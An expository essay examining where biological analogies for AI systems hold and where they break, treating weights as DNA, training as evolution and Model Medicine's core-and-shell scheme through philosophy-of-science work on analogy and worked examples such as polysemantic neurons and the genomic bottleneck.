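# Where biological analogies for AI systems hold and where they break

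## What is being compared: AI models and living things

A biological analogy for artificial intelligence describes an AI system in terms taken from genetics, evolution, embryology or clinical medicine. Researchers call a model's internal numbers its DNA, liken its training to evolution or to the growth of an embryo, and describe correcting its behaviour as treatment. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, went further and proposed a discipline based on these analogies, with its own genetics, developmental biology and clinical practice.

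People draw conclusions from these comparisons. Someone who thinks of further training as a medical treatment will expect side effects and test for them. Someone who thinks of training as evolution may expect the model to have goals that its makers did not choose. Whether such expectations are sound depends on how similarly models and organisms work, so judging them requires a fairly detailed understanding of how each comes to behave as it does.

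### From random numbers to a working agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its core is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect) before training, and it normally stays the same afterwards.

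Olmo 3, a pair of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a good example to study. Most developers publish only a model's final weights, if anything, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, also released the data, the code and the intermediate states. The larger model has 32 billion weights.

Those weights begin as random numbers, and a network in this state produces gibberish. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the previous generation, drew every weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, so about 95 per cent of them lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Olmo 3 largely follows OLMo 2's design and training.

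Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of real text and computes a probability for every token that might follow, a token being a word or part of a word. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The error, or loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight w, how the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little, and shifts all the weights together in the direction that lowers the loss:

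w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η is small, and working systems add refinements to the rule. For the larger Olmo 3 model, η peaked at 0.0006 and each round used about 8 million tokens. Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so the model went through between 650,000 and 700,000 rounds, each of which could change all 32 billion weights.

The developers then trained two copies of the pretrained model separately, each on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 69.7 on their mathematics suite, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the two copies and 48.4 for the pretrained model. Training on another 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000, but its mathematics score fell to 61.4.

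Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Anyone with the file can reload those weights exactly. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's training alone, starting at step 0, before the first update.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through several rounds of it. The developers first trained the model to imitate about 2.25 million worked examples, only 290 of which were about its own identity. Next they took 200,000 pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, and adjusted the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several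 answers to each of roughly 100,000 prompts, a checking program or another model scored them, and the updates made high-scoring answers more likely.

Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, which is consistent with Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works*, a teaching page that puts most of the cost in these stages. Ettinger and colleagues later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days. The model's score on one test of following instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its rating for general chat fell by five points.

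A developer can also train one base model in several ways. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model: one towards explicit reasoning, one towards conversation, and one that uses reinforcement learning without any worked examples.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stop changing. To answer a question, the computer runs the text through the network, reading the weights without changing them. The input text does change from one use to the next, and includes the operator's standing instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. One reason for keeping the weights fixed, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), is that continual updates are expensive and complicated. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file of weights, and no longer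 apply once that file changes. In one exception, described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers had a language model edit its own weights.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, often with memory or instruction files that it can edit. OpenClaw, a platform for running agents, keeps the operating instructions in a file named AGENTS.md and the persona in SOUL.md, according to its documentation page *agent workspace*. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template includes the line "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." The template also uses biological vocabulary, calling the agent's start-up file a "birth certificate".

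An agent's behaviour can therefore change substantially and lastingly while its weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory of verdicts and corrections from earlier tasks. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only consult a static collection of documents. Adding the memory also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

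### From DNA to descendants

An organism starts with DNA, a long molecule whose sequence of chemical units it inherits from its parent or parents. Biologists call this inherited DNA the genotype. The phenotype is the organism's observable traits, such as height or behaviour, which result from both the genotype and the environment. For example, genetically identical plant cuttings grow to different heights in rich and poor soil.

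Development is the passage from fertilised egg to adult. The egg divides repeatedly, and the resulting cells become nerve, liver or blood. Nearly all of them carry the same DNA as the egg, but different genes are active in each type. The DNA doesn't describe every part of the body. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) summarises the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's argument that the genome specifies rules for wiring a brain but not the strength of each connection, and that experience then tunes the circuits.

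Animals learn largely through changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, while their DNA sequence stays the same. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, Baxter (2025) contrasts this with gradient descent, which uses information from across the entire network to adjust a single weight. Baxter thinks animal brains are unlikely to do this; a biologically plausible rule would use only local information.

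Parents pass on their DNA with occasional random changes, called mutations, and in sexual species each child receives a mixture from two parents. Parents store what they learn in their synapses, not their DNA, so a violinist's child does not inherit the ability to play. Selection happens in a population when some inherited variants lead the individuals carrying them to leave more surviving offspring, so those variants become more common over the generations. This does not require any individual's DNA to change, and no process predicts which mutations would help.

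An organism thus stores what it inherits and what it learns in separate places, while a language model stores nearly everything in its weights. The weights resemble DNA in that every copy of the model has them and they stay fixed during use, and they resemble synapses in that exposure to data sets them. Jeong calls this arrangement "bizarre" from a biological point of view and proposes splitting the weights into three layers: a stable one for basic abilities, a second for specialised knowledge, and a third that changes with experience. Jeong offers this design as a hypothesis that still needs to be built and tested.

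### The comparisons in use

Researchers disagree about what a model's DNA is, perhaps because one side of the comparison has one store and the other has two. Jeong uses the term for the weights. In *Higher Structures in Deep Learning* (2026), the genotype is a plan of the network's connections and the phenotype is the working network that an algorithm builds from it, so the weights are part of the phenotype. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses the word for a short list of numbers that summarises how a model behaves. The paper computes a list for each of 305 models and builds a family tree from the results. A geneticist would probably call such a summary a phenotype, since it comes from observed behaviour, though it may still work well for tracing descent.

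The meaning of "evolution" varies just as much. Writers on AI safety usually compare evolution to a single training run. They point out that selection for reproduction produced humans, who pursue many things besides reproduction, and ask whether training could go wrong in a similar way. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) applies the term to changes in published network designs over the years. The paper acknowledges one difference, which is that biological lineages do not communicate, whereas researchers read one another's papers.

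| Comparison | Who draws it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and DNA | Jeong | To explain why one model behaves differently under different instructions, and why two models differ under the same instructions |
| Training and evolution | Writers on AI safety | To judge whether a trained system will pursue the goal its developers trained it for |
| Training and development | Jeong; as language acquisition, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* | To study how abilities take shape in the course of training |
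| Fine-tuning and treatment | Jeong | To match each intervention to a diagnosis and to look for harm it may cause |
| Model families and lineages | *LLM DNA*; Jeong | To trace which model descends from which, and what weaknesses relatives share |

### Model Medicine and its vocabulary

Jeong appears more than once in the table because *Model Medicine*, published in March 2026, combines genetics, development and medicine in one scheme. Jeong, who has a medical degree and works in a computer science department in South Korea, sorts AI research into fifteen subdisciplines. Studying what happens inside a network counts as anatomy and physiology, and studying training counts as developmental biology. For therapy, *Model Medicine* compares changing the prompt to changing a patient's lifestyle, editing a few chosen weights to giving a targeted drug, and full fine-tuning to chemotherapy.

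The scheme rests on a distinction between core and shell. The core is the weights. Jeong compares them to DNA on the ground that they do not change while the model runs, yet set the range of what it can do. Around the core lie the shells, which together make up everything else that shapes behaviour:

- The hardware shell consists of the processors, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision of the calculation.
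- The hard shell consists of explicit instructions, both the rules common to all agents in a system and the persona of a particular agent.
- The soft shell is the surroundings: the available tools, the starting situation, and the conversation and memory files that build up over time.

In an OpenClaw agent, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md belong to the hard shell and the daily notes to the soft shell. Fine-tuning alters the core, while a new prompt alters only the shell. The distinction is useful, and Jeong reports experiments in which behaviour depended on the combination of core and shell. But the boundary is less clear than the picture of nested layers suggests. Quantisation changes the weights by rounding them to lower precision, yet Jeong assigns it to the hardware shell and treats a 4-bit copy of a model as having the same core as the original.

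Model Medicine is a proposal, and Jeong says most of its parts are untested. A tool for scanning a model's internals works, and the experiments support the core-and-shell scheme. An index of model temperament had no validation beyond initial case studies, three of the five planned layers of diagnosis existed only as concepts, and Jeong describes the part on therapy as "entirely theoretical". As of March, Jeong had used the format for case reports only once. The second paper in the series, *M-CARE* (2026), followed in April with an atlas of 20 cases and some experimental validation.

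Jeong calls the relation between models and organisms "structural isomorphism" and denies that the case for a medical framework rests on analogy. Yet Jeong lists "the biological analogy's valid range" as an open question and considers finding where the correspondence breaks down as important as finding where it holds. One break Jeong already identifies is how quickly and directly a model can change its own shell. An agent can rewrite its persona file in milliseconds, without the molecular steps that lie between a gene and its effects, and one OpenClaw agent rewrote its file repeatedly within a month. Jeong expects further divergences and asks other researchers to help map them.

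## How to judge how far an analogy extends

Philosophers of science have long studied how to find where a correspondence breaks down, as Jeong hopes to do for models and organisms. Much of the recent work starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 analysis of how scientists reason from a system they understand to one they do not.

### Similarities, differences and the links between them

In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable to think" that the other planets had living creatures, because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and take their light from it, and some of them turn on an axis and have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) follows Hesse in setting out the argument for Mars in two columns. The earth is the source, the thing already understood, and Mars is the target, the thing the conclusion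 is about.

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

The first four rows are the positive analogy, the properties the two planets are known to share. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the lower temperatures on Mars. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the earth but still undecided for Mars, and the conclusion of an analogical argument always comes from this group.

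Hesse called relations across a row horizontal and relations down a column vertical. A horizontal relation is a similarity between the two planets. A vertical relation holds within one of them, for example between the earth's water and its living things. The horizontal relations in Reid's argument are strong, but the vertical ones are weak. Sunlight matters to life on earth, but Reid did not show that the listed properties are enough to produce life. The earth's moon is sunlit, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, but nothing lives there.

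Reid knew that people tend to see more similarity than there is. He pointed out that ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies and relied instead on animals whose insides they thought were close to ours. Later anatomists found many mistakes.

Hesse therefore required a causal relation, within the source, between the shared properties and the inferred one. She also ruled out any analogy whose target was known to lack an essential property of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats both conditions as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in the laboratory and lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity, from the colour of its light to a sulphurous smell. The prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the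 thirteenth. He still wanted it tested, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." For the second condition, which properties count as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Some similarities also matter more than others. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Pressure drives water through a pipe much as voltage drives current through a wire, though water and current look nothing alike. Surface features still strongly influence which comparisons come to mind. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to find a persuasive analogy for a scenario whose structure matched that of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used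 the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. AI's many borrowed words, such as "neuron", "memory" and the "birth certificate" in OpenClaw's template, create surface matches before anyone has compared the underlying relations.

Sharing a lot of structure is not enough to make an analogy strong either. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument is weaker for Mars today than for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, even though Mars is now frozen too and so matches Antarctica more closely. Cold works against life, and the early planet was probably warmer.

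In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) starts with the vertical relations, which connect properties within the source or within the target. A good argument needs what Bartha calls a prior association, a clearly stated connection in the source between the shared properties and the inferred one. It also needs potential for generalisation, which means that no known difference blocks the same connection in the target. A difference that blocks it is a critical difference.

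A case from geometry makes this exact. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Someone might guess by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but the only differences that count are those that would stop the proof from carrying over. The proof for rectangles with sides a and b uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal:

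ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)²

The same fact holds for three numbers. Applied to the three face areas ab, bc and ca of a box with surface area S, it gives

(abc)² ≤ (S/6)³

with equality only for the cube. The connection survives the step to three dimensions, and the guess is correct.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, objects that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on particular facts about the things compared. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule and offers the two requirements as guidance for an advocate of an analogy and a moderately sceptical critic. This seems a fair compromise. For AI, it means that a critic can use the requirements to decide where to look, but needs facts about neural networks to determine whether a difference is critical.

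### Learning about a target that is hard to study

Looking for critical differences takes some knowledge of the target, which can make the exercise seem circular. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. For example, researchers test a suspected poison on rats because they cannot test it on people. But to be sure that rats are a suitable substitute, they would apparently have to know already how the poison acts in people, and then they would not need the rats.

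Steel's answer is to compare the two systems only where they are most likely to differ in ways that matter. Trott recounts the main example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. They compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage is similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second stage, mice detoxify the products very effectively, whereas rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and human cells in laboratory dishes showed the same mutation. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

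Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, largely accepts the method but observes that it can show that a cause operates in the target without showing how, since different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern. *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that the method is unlikely to help researchers in economics and public policy make predictions from the kinds of evidence they prefer.

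Researchers can often escape the circle more easily with AI, because they can experiment on the target itself. If an analogy with medicine suggests that fine-tuning will have side effects, they can fine-tune a model and measure whether it does. Analogies matter most where such tests are impossible, above all for systems that nobody has built yet. But the mechanisms of those systems are also the hardest to compare with anything.

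### Prediction, persuasion and research strategy

The arguments about Mars and aflatoxins are predictive analogies, because they conclude that the target has some property. Hesse also recognised that analogies can be used to persuade. A speaker who compares the state to a father and its citizens to children wants listeners to accept a moral conclusion, perhaps that citizens owe the state obedience. Jeong's comparison of full fine-tuning to chemotherapy may affect readers in a similar way, since it makes the procedure sound harsh whether or not anyone has measured the harm.

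Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, add a third use, which they call generative. A generative analogy carries over a way of investigating a problem. They later apply this idea to drug trials and machine learning. In their example, after James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins purely as a coding problem. DNA has four chemical letters and proteins contain twenty kinds of amino acid, so the task was to translate a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one.

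Describing DNA as a code raises questions that a codebreaker would know how to approach. If two DNA letters stood for each amino acid, there would be 4² = 16 combinations, too few for the 20 amino acids. Three letters give 4³ = 64, which is more than enough. Scientists began testing coding schemes on the best computers of the time. For this to be worthwhile, DNA only had to pose the same kind of problem as a written cipher, not resemble one in its other properties.

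Generative analogies can also fail. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin argued that atoms are vortices, like smoke rings in a fluid. The comparison captured some features of atoms but did not lead to fruitful research. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest, without analysing the case fully, that the critical difference was the atom's internal structure, which methods from vortex theory could not usefully investigate. They add that such failures are hard to find because scientists usually abandon an unproductive approach without writing it up. The recorded examples therefore probably make generative analogies look more reliable than they are.

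An analogy can also guide research for too long. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object, until quantum theory explained the light in an entirely different way. That mismatch eventually became obvious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worse outcome, in which an analogy becomes entrenched and researchers start to produce data that fit it. Anyone who classifies the faults of AI models as diseases has reason to watch for this.

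### Whether the medical framework rests on an isomorphism

Jeong makes a strong claim in saying that Model Medicine rests on "structural isomorphism" and not on analogy. An isomorphism pairs every element of one system with exactly one element of the other, so that any relations among the first system's elements also hold among their partners, whereas an analogy only has to pair some of the elements.

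Physics has clear cases in which two laws share one mathematical form. For a wire, Ohm's law states that the voltage difference Δv equals the current i times a constant resistance R:

Δv = iR

For an ideal fluid in a pipe, Poiseuille's law states that the pressure difference Δp equals the rate of flow F times a constant k:

Δp = Fk

If pressure replaces voltage and flow replaces current, the electrical law becomes the hydraulic one. Anyone who knows that doubling the current doubles the voltage difference can conclude that doubling the flow doubles the pressure difference.

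Jeong argues differently, by comparing how physicians and engineers diagnose problems. A physician cannot see a patient's liver, so they rely on signs such as jaundice, reported symptoms such as fatigue, and blood tests and scans. They then compare the results with known conditions, treat the patient and check the response. An engineer cannot directly perceive why a model produces falsehoods either, and has to follow similar steps. Jeong concludes that both face the same "epistemological situation", in which they have to assess and repair a complex system whose internal states are partly observable.

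That may well be right, but the similarity is between the predicaments of physicians and engineers. It does not match the parts of a body to the parts of a model, or show that the parts are related in the same way. A geologist monitoring a volcano is in much the same predicament, but that is no reason to infer that a volcano is organized like a body.

Even a perfect formal match is, by itself, little evidence of further similarity. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions if it holds in one, and holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the shared logic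 has no connection with the reason swans flock.

Jeong's argument works better as a generative analogy. Like Gamow, Jeong compares two problems and recommends the methods developed for one to people working on the other. The same is true of Jeong's more practical argument, that medicine would give a common map to researchers who now work in separate communities on interpretability, safety, alignment and evaluation. Neither argument needs an isomorphism, and their success depends on whether medical procedures reveal useful things about models. But Jeong also defines Model Medicine by the principle that AI models, like organisms, have "heritable traits" and "treatable states". Conclusions drawn from those similarities are predictions, and the fact that the two fields face similar problems is not evidence for them.

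### A worked case: the artificial neuron

Neural networks are named after the brain, and engineers call each unit of a network a neuron. A biological neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends pulses along a fibre called an axon. An artificial neuron is essentially a row of weights. The computer multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sum, often after one more simple operation, is the neuron's activation.

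Researchers who first tried to interpret these networks tended to expect each neuron to have one meaning. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trace this expectation partly to the comparison with biology. Scientists can isolate and measure a real neuron, so the artificial one seemed a natural object of study too. Vectors in physics encouraged the same expectation, because each number in them typically gives a distance along one axis. Convenience probably also played a part, since the activations of single neurons are easy to record.

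Some neurons in ResNet50, a network that classifies images, responded to confusing mixtures of things. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, which means they have several meanings.

Solinsky and Pakhomov explain this with linear algebra. The state of a network at a given point is a list of numbers, h. Suppose that a network with three numbers gives each of three concepts its own position: (1, 0, 0) stands for "noun", (0, 1, 0) for "singular" and (0, 0, 1) for "animal". Another network could use (2, 1, 1) for the first concept, (1, 2, 1) for the second and (1, 1, 2) for the third, and then every position carries some of all three. Let M be the matrix that converts the first code into the second, and let W be the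 matrix by which the next layer multiplies its input. If WM⁻¹ replaces W in the second network, the conversion cancels out:

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

Both networks then give the same output for every input, so nothing in their behaviour favours the tidy code over the mixed one. Some layers in real networks also apply a function to each position separately. This breaks the equivalence and tends to concentrate meaning in single neurons, but many mixed neurons remain.

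Researchers have since turned to other units. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites h as a much longer list of numbers, or features, almost all of which are zero at any one time. Solinsky and Pakhomov used lists 32 times as long as h. The extra length allows for a network holding more concepts than it has positions, which a change of code alone would not explain. Individual features usually have a recognisable meaning. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the "plural" features from the state of a small language model, Pythia-70M, the model followed phrases such as "the men in the park" with singular verbs. This is good evidence that the features influence what the model writes. They acknowledge that people must still judge whether an autoencoder has found the network's real units of meaning.

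The reason the analogy failed is less obvious. Solinsky and Pakhomov emphasise real differences between the two kinds of neuron: a biological neuron's pulses carry complex messages, and simulating one such neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. But these differences do not explain the mistaken expectation, because many biological neurons also respond to mixtures. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, for example, single cells often respond to combinations of what the animal sees and which task it is doing, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. A researcher who had started from those cells would have correctly expected mixed neurons in artificial networks.

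In Bartha's terms, the prior association was missing. Being a separate physical cell does not make a neuron respond to only one thing, so there was no sound connection to carry over from the brain. The similar outcome also does not show that brains and networks mix meanings for the same reason. The argument about W and M depends on exact matrix multiplication, and the brain may mix meanings for quite different reasons.

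### Five questions to ask of a comparison

The work of Hesse, Gentner, Bartha and Steel suggests five questions to ask about any comparison between an AI system and a living thing. To test them, suppose someone argues that weights are a model's DNA, so models derived from it cannot inherit what it has learned, just as a violinist's children do not inherit the ability to play.

1. What corresponds to what? The weights correspond to DNA, training to the violinist's practice, and the derived model to the violinist's child.
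2. Which causal relation carries the conclusion? Practice changes the violinist's synapses, not the DNA that the child inherits.
3. Does that relation exist in the AI system? It does not. Training changes the weights themselves, and the derived model starts from the changed weights.
4. Which difference would break the conclusion? It would fail in any system that keeps inherited and learned information in the same place, and a language model does so. That weights are numbers and DNA is a molecule makes no difference here.
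5. Has anyone measured the conclusion in AI directly? The developers of Olmo 3 have done so in effect: the model they derived to handle longer texts kept more than half of the gain in mathematics from the stage before. Where a measurement of this kind exists, it outweighs the analogy.

The same comparison better supports a slightly different conclusion, that a new agent given only another agent's weights starts without what that agent stored in its memory files, because the weights don't contain it. The violinist's child likewise starts without the violinist's skill. The questions also work for generative analogies, where the conclusion is that a method from biology or medicine will be productive when applied to AI. The fifth question then becomes whether anyone has learned something by using the method on AI systems.

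## Weights as genes: constitution, environment and behaviour

Treating the weights as DNA led to a false conclusion about the violinist's children, because weights also hold what a model has learned. Better candidates for the genome might include the code that defines and trains the network, the training data and the starting weights. DNA is compact, it is in place before the organism has any experience, and cells use it throughout their lives. A candidate may match DNA in one of these respects but not the others.

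### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has a little over 3 billion pairs of chemical units, called bases. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence needs about

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain is far larger. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts it at about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how much information a full list of these connections would take. With roughly 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the list needs

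10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

Other ways of counting the genome make little difference. *evolution could encode the brain in dna* counts the copies from both parents, which gives 1.5 gigabytes. It also cites estimates that between 8.2 and 80.4 per cent of DNA is functional, depending on the definition. These corrections at most double the capacity or divide it by about twelve.

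Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and it is why the genome has to hold wiring rules instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. The bottleneck may not apply to small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection would have only 302² ≈ 91,000 entries, while its genome holds about 200 million bits.

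In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, built an artificial version of the bottleneck. Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 parameters, nearly all of them weights. A second, "genomic" network had only 1,973 parameters. Every neuron in the main network had a binary label, and the genomic network used the labels of two neurons to compute the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network briefly, adjusted the genomic network to approximate the resulting weights, and used its output as the main network's new starting weights. After 500 rounds of this, the genomic network could generate a main network that classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training of its own. A network with random weights classified 10 per cent correctly, and a fully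 trained one about 98 per cent.

Compression also changed what some networks learned. A simulated cheetah trained in the usual way often moved by tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, but cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. But a network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The method also lets training rewrite the genome in every round, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result on two other tasks, where the networks performed as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible weights.

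To create a bottleneck, these researchers had to add a second network, which ordinary language models don't have. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, more than 2,600 times as much as the genome, and its file stores the strength of every connection directly. Engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining weights would still take up over 250 times as much space as the genome.

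The weights are therefore a blueprint of the network, but the genome is not a blueprint of the body. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that distinct parts of a blueprint correspond to distinct parts of the product, whereas many stretches of DNA act together to shape the body indirectly. The weights' effect on behaviour is also indirect and spread over many numbers, so there is good reason to expect that no single weight encodes honesty, just as no single gene encodes height.

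### Other candidates for the genome

| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Code defining a network's architecture | kilobytes |
| Human genome | 0.75 gigabytes |
| Weights of the larger Olmo 3 model, at 16 bits each | 64 gigabytes |
| A trillion weights, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes |
| Olmo 3's pretraining text, at about 4 bytes per token | 20 terabytes |
| List of the human brain's connections | 460 terabytes |

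The architecture and training recipe come closest to the genome's role in development. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the repository of code that trains and runs a system, learning within a lifetime to the training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained system. Size supports this match, since *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* puts the architecture at only kilobytes of code. Like a genome, the code precedes experience and leaves most connection strengths to be set later. But a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, whereas a language model's code gives it almost no inborn dispositions, and with random weights it produces gibberish.

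The training data is a better place to look for the origin of a model's traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the main dimensions along which Gemma 2 27B's roles, or personas, differ were nearly identical before and after the fine-tuning that turned the model into an assistant. This suggests that the dimensions came from the pretraining text. Yet the data resembles an upbringing more than a genome in two respects. A finished model doesn't keep the text, whereas a cell keeps its DNA and continues to use it. Training also condenses a large amount of text into a much smaller file, whereas an embryo develops into an organism that would take far more information to describe than its genome contains.

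A network's starting weights could also be compared to a genome. Midler and Vazquez (2026) treat evolution as the process that sets a network's initial condition, from which learning proceeds. In pretraining, this genome would be random numbers. The comparison makes more sense for fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights. The same weights can therefore count as learned in pretraining and innate in fine-tuning.

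Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* treats the weights as gene-like. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to human evolution, and human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its input text while its weights stay the same. Zador takes a middle position, arguing that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, so "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". That seems right, and it means that no part of a language model does everything a genome does. In storage and transmission, the weights are more like learned connections. They can still stand in for a genotype in an argument that needs only a fixed constitution and a changing environment.

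### One constitution in several environments

Jeong makes an argument of this kind, that a model's behaviour results from its weights and its instructions together. Geneticists have a precise way to describe such joint effects. Suppose a grower takes cuttings from two plants, A and B, raises some of each in poor soil and some in rich soil, and measures their heights in centimetres:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
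|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 20 | 60 |
| Plant B | 30 | 40 |

Rich soil adds 40 cm to A but 10 cm to B. This is a gene–environment interaction, meaning the effect of the environment depends on the genotype. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, 40 − 10 = 30 cm. If it were zero, the grower could predict any height by adding a fixed amount for the plant to a fixed amount for the soil. In this example, B grows taller in poor soil and A grows taller in rich soil. Biologists call the full range of outcomes that one genotype gives across environments its norm of reaction, and each row of the table shows two points on it.

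Heritability is a different quantity. In its broad sense, it is the share of the variance in a trait, within some population, that comes from genetic differences. If the grower has equal numbers of all four combinations, the variance in height is 218.75. The soil accounts for 156.25 of this, the interaction for 56.25 and the difference between the plants' average heights for 6.25. Heritability is then

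6.25 / 218.75 ≈ 3 per cent

If the grower switches entirely to rich soil, all the remaining differences in height come from the genotype, and heritability rises to 100 per cent although no gene has changed. Neither figure measures how many of one plant's 60 cm came from its genes. That question has no answer, because a plant needs both genes and soil to grow at all.

Language models show the same dependence on the population. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes simulated discussions among agents that ran on different models and had different personas. With two models in the discussion, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variance in how much agents commented. This rose to 15.6 per cent with three models and 31.7 per cent with four, while the persona's share fell from 8.6 to 5.6 per cent. The four-model runs also drew on a slightly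 different pool of models, which is itself a change in the population.

Other studies found very different shares of variance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in scores and the model for at most 2.6 per cent. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the persona accounted for less than 4 per cent and the situation for about 39 per cent. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. *Stable Personas* also included personas that called for extreme behaviour, which probably increased the variance between personas.

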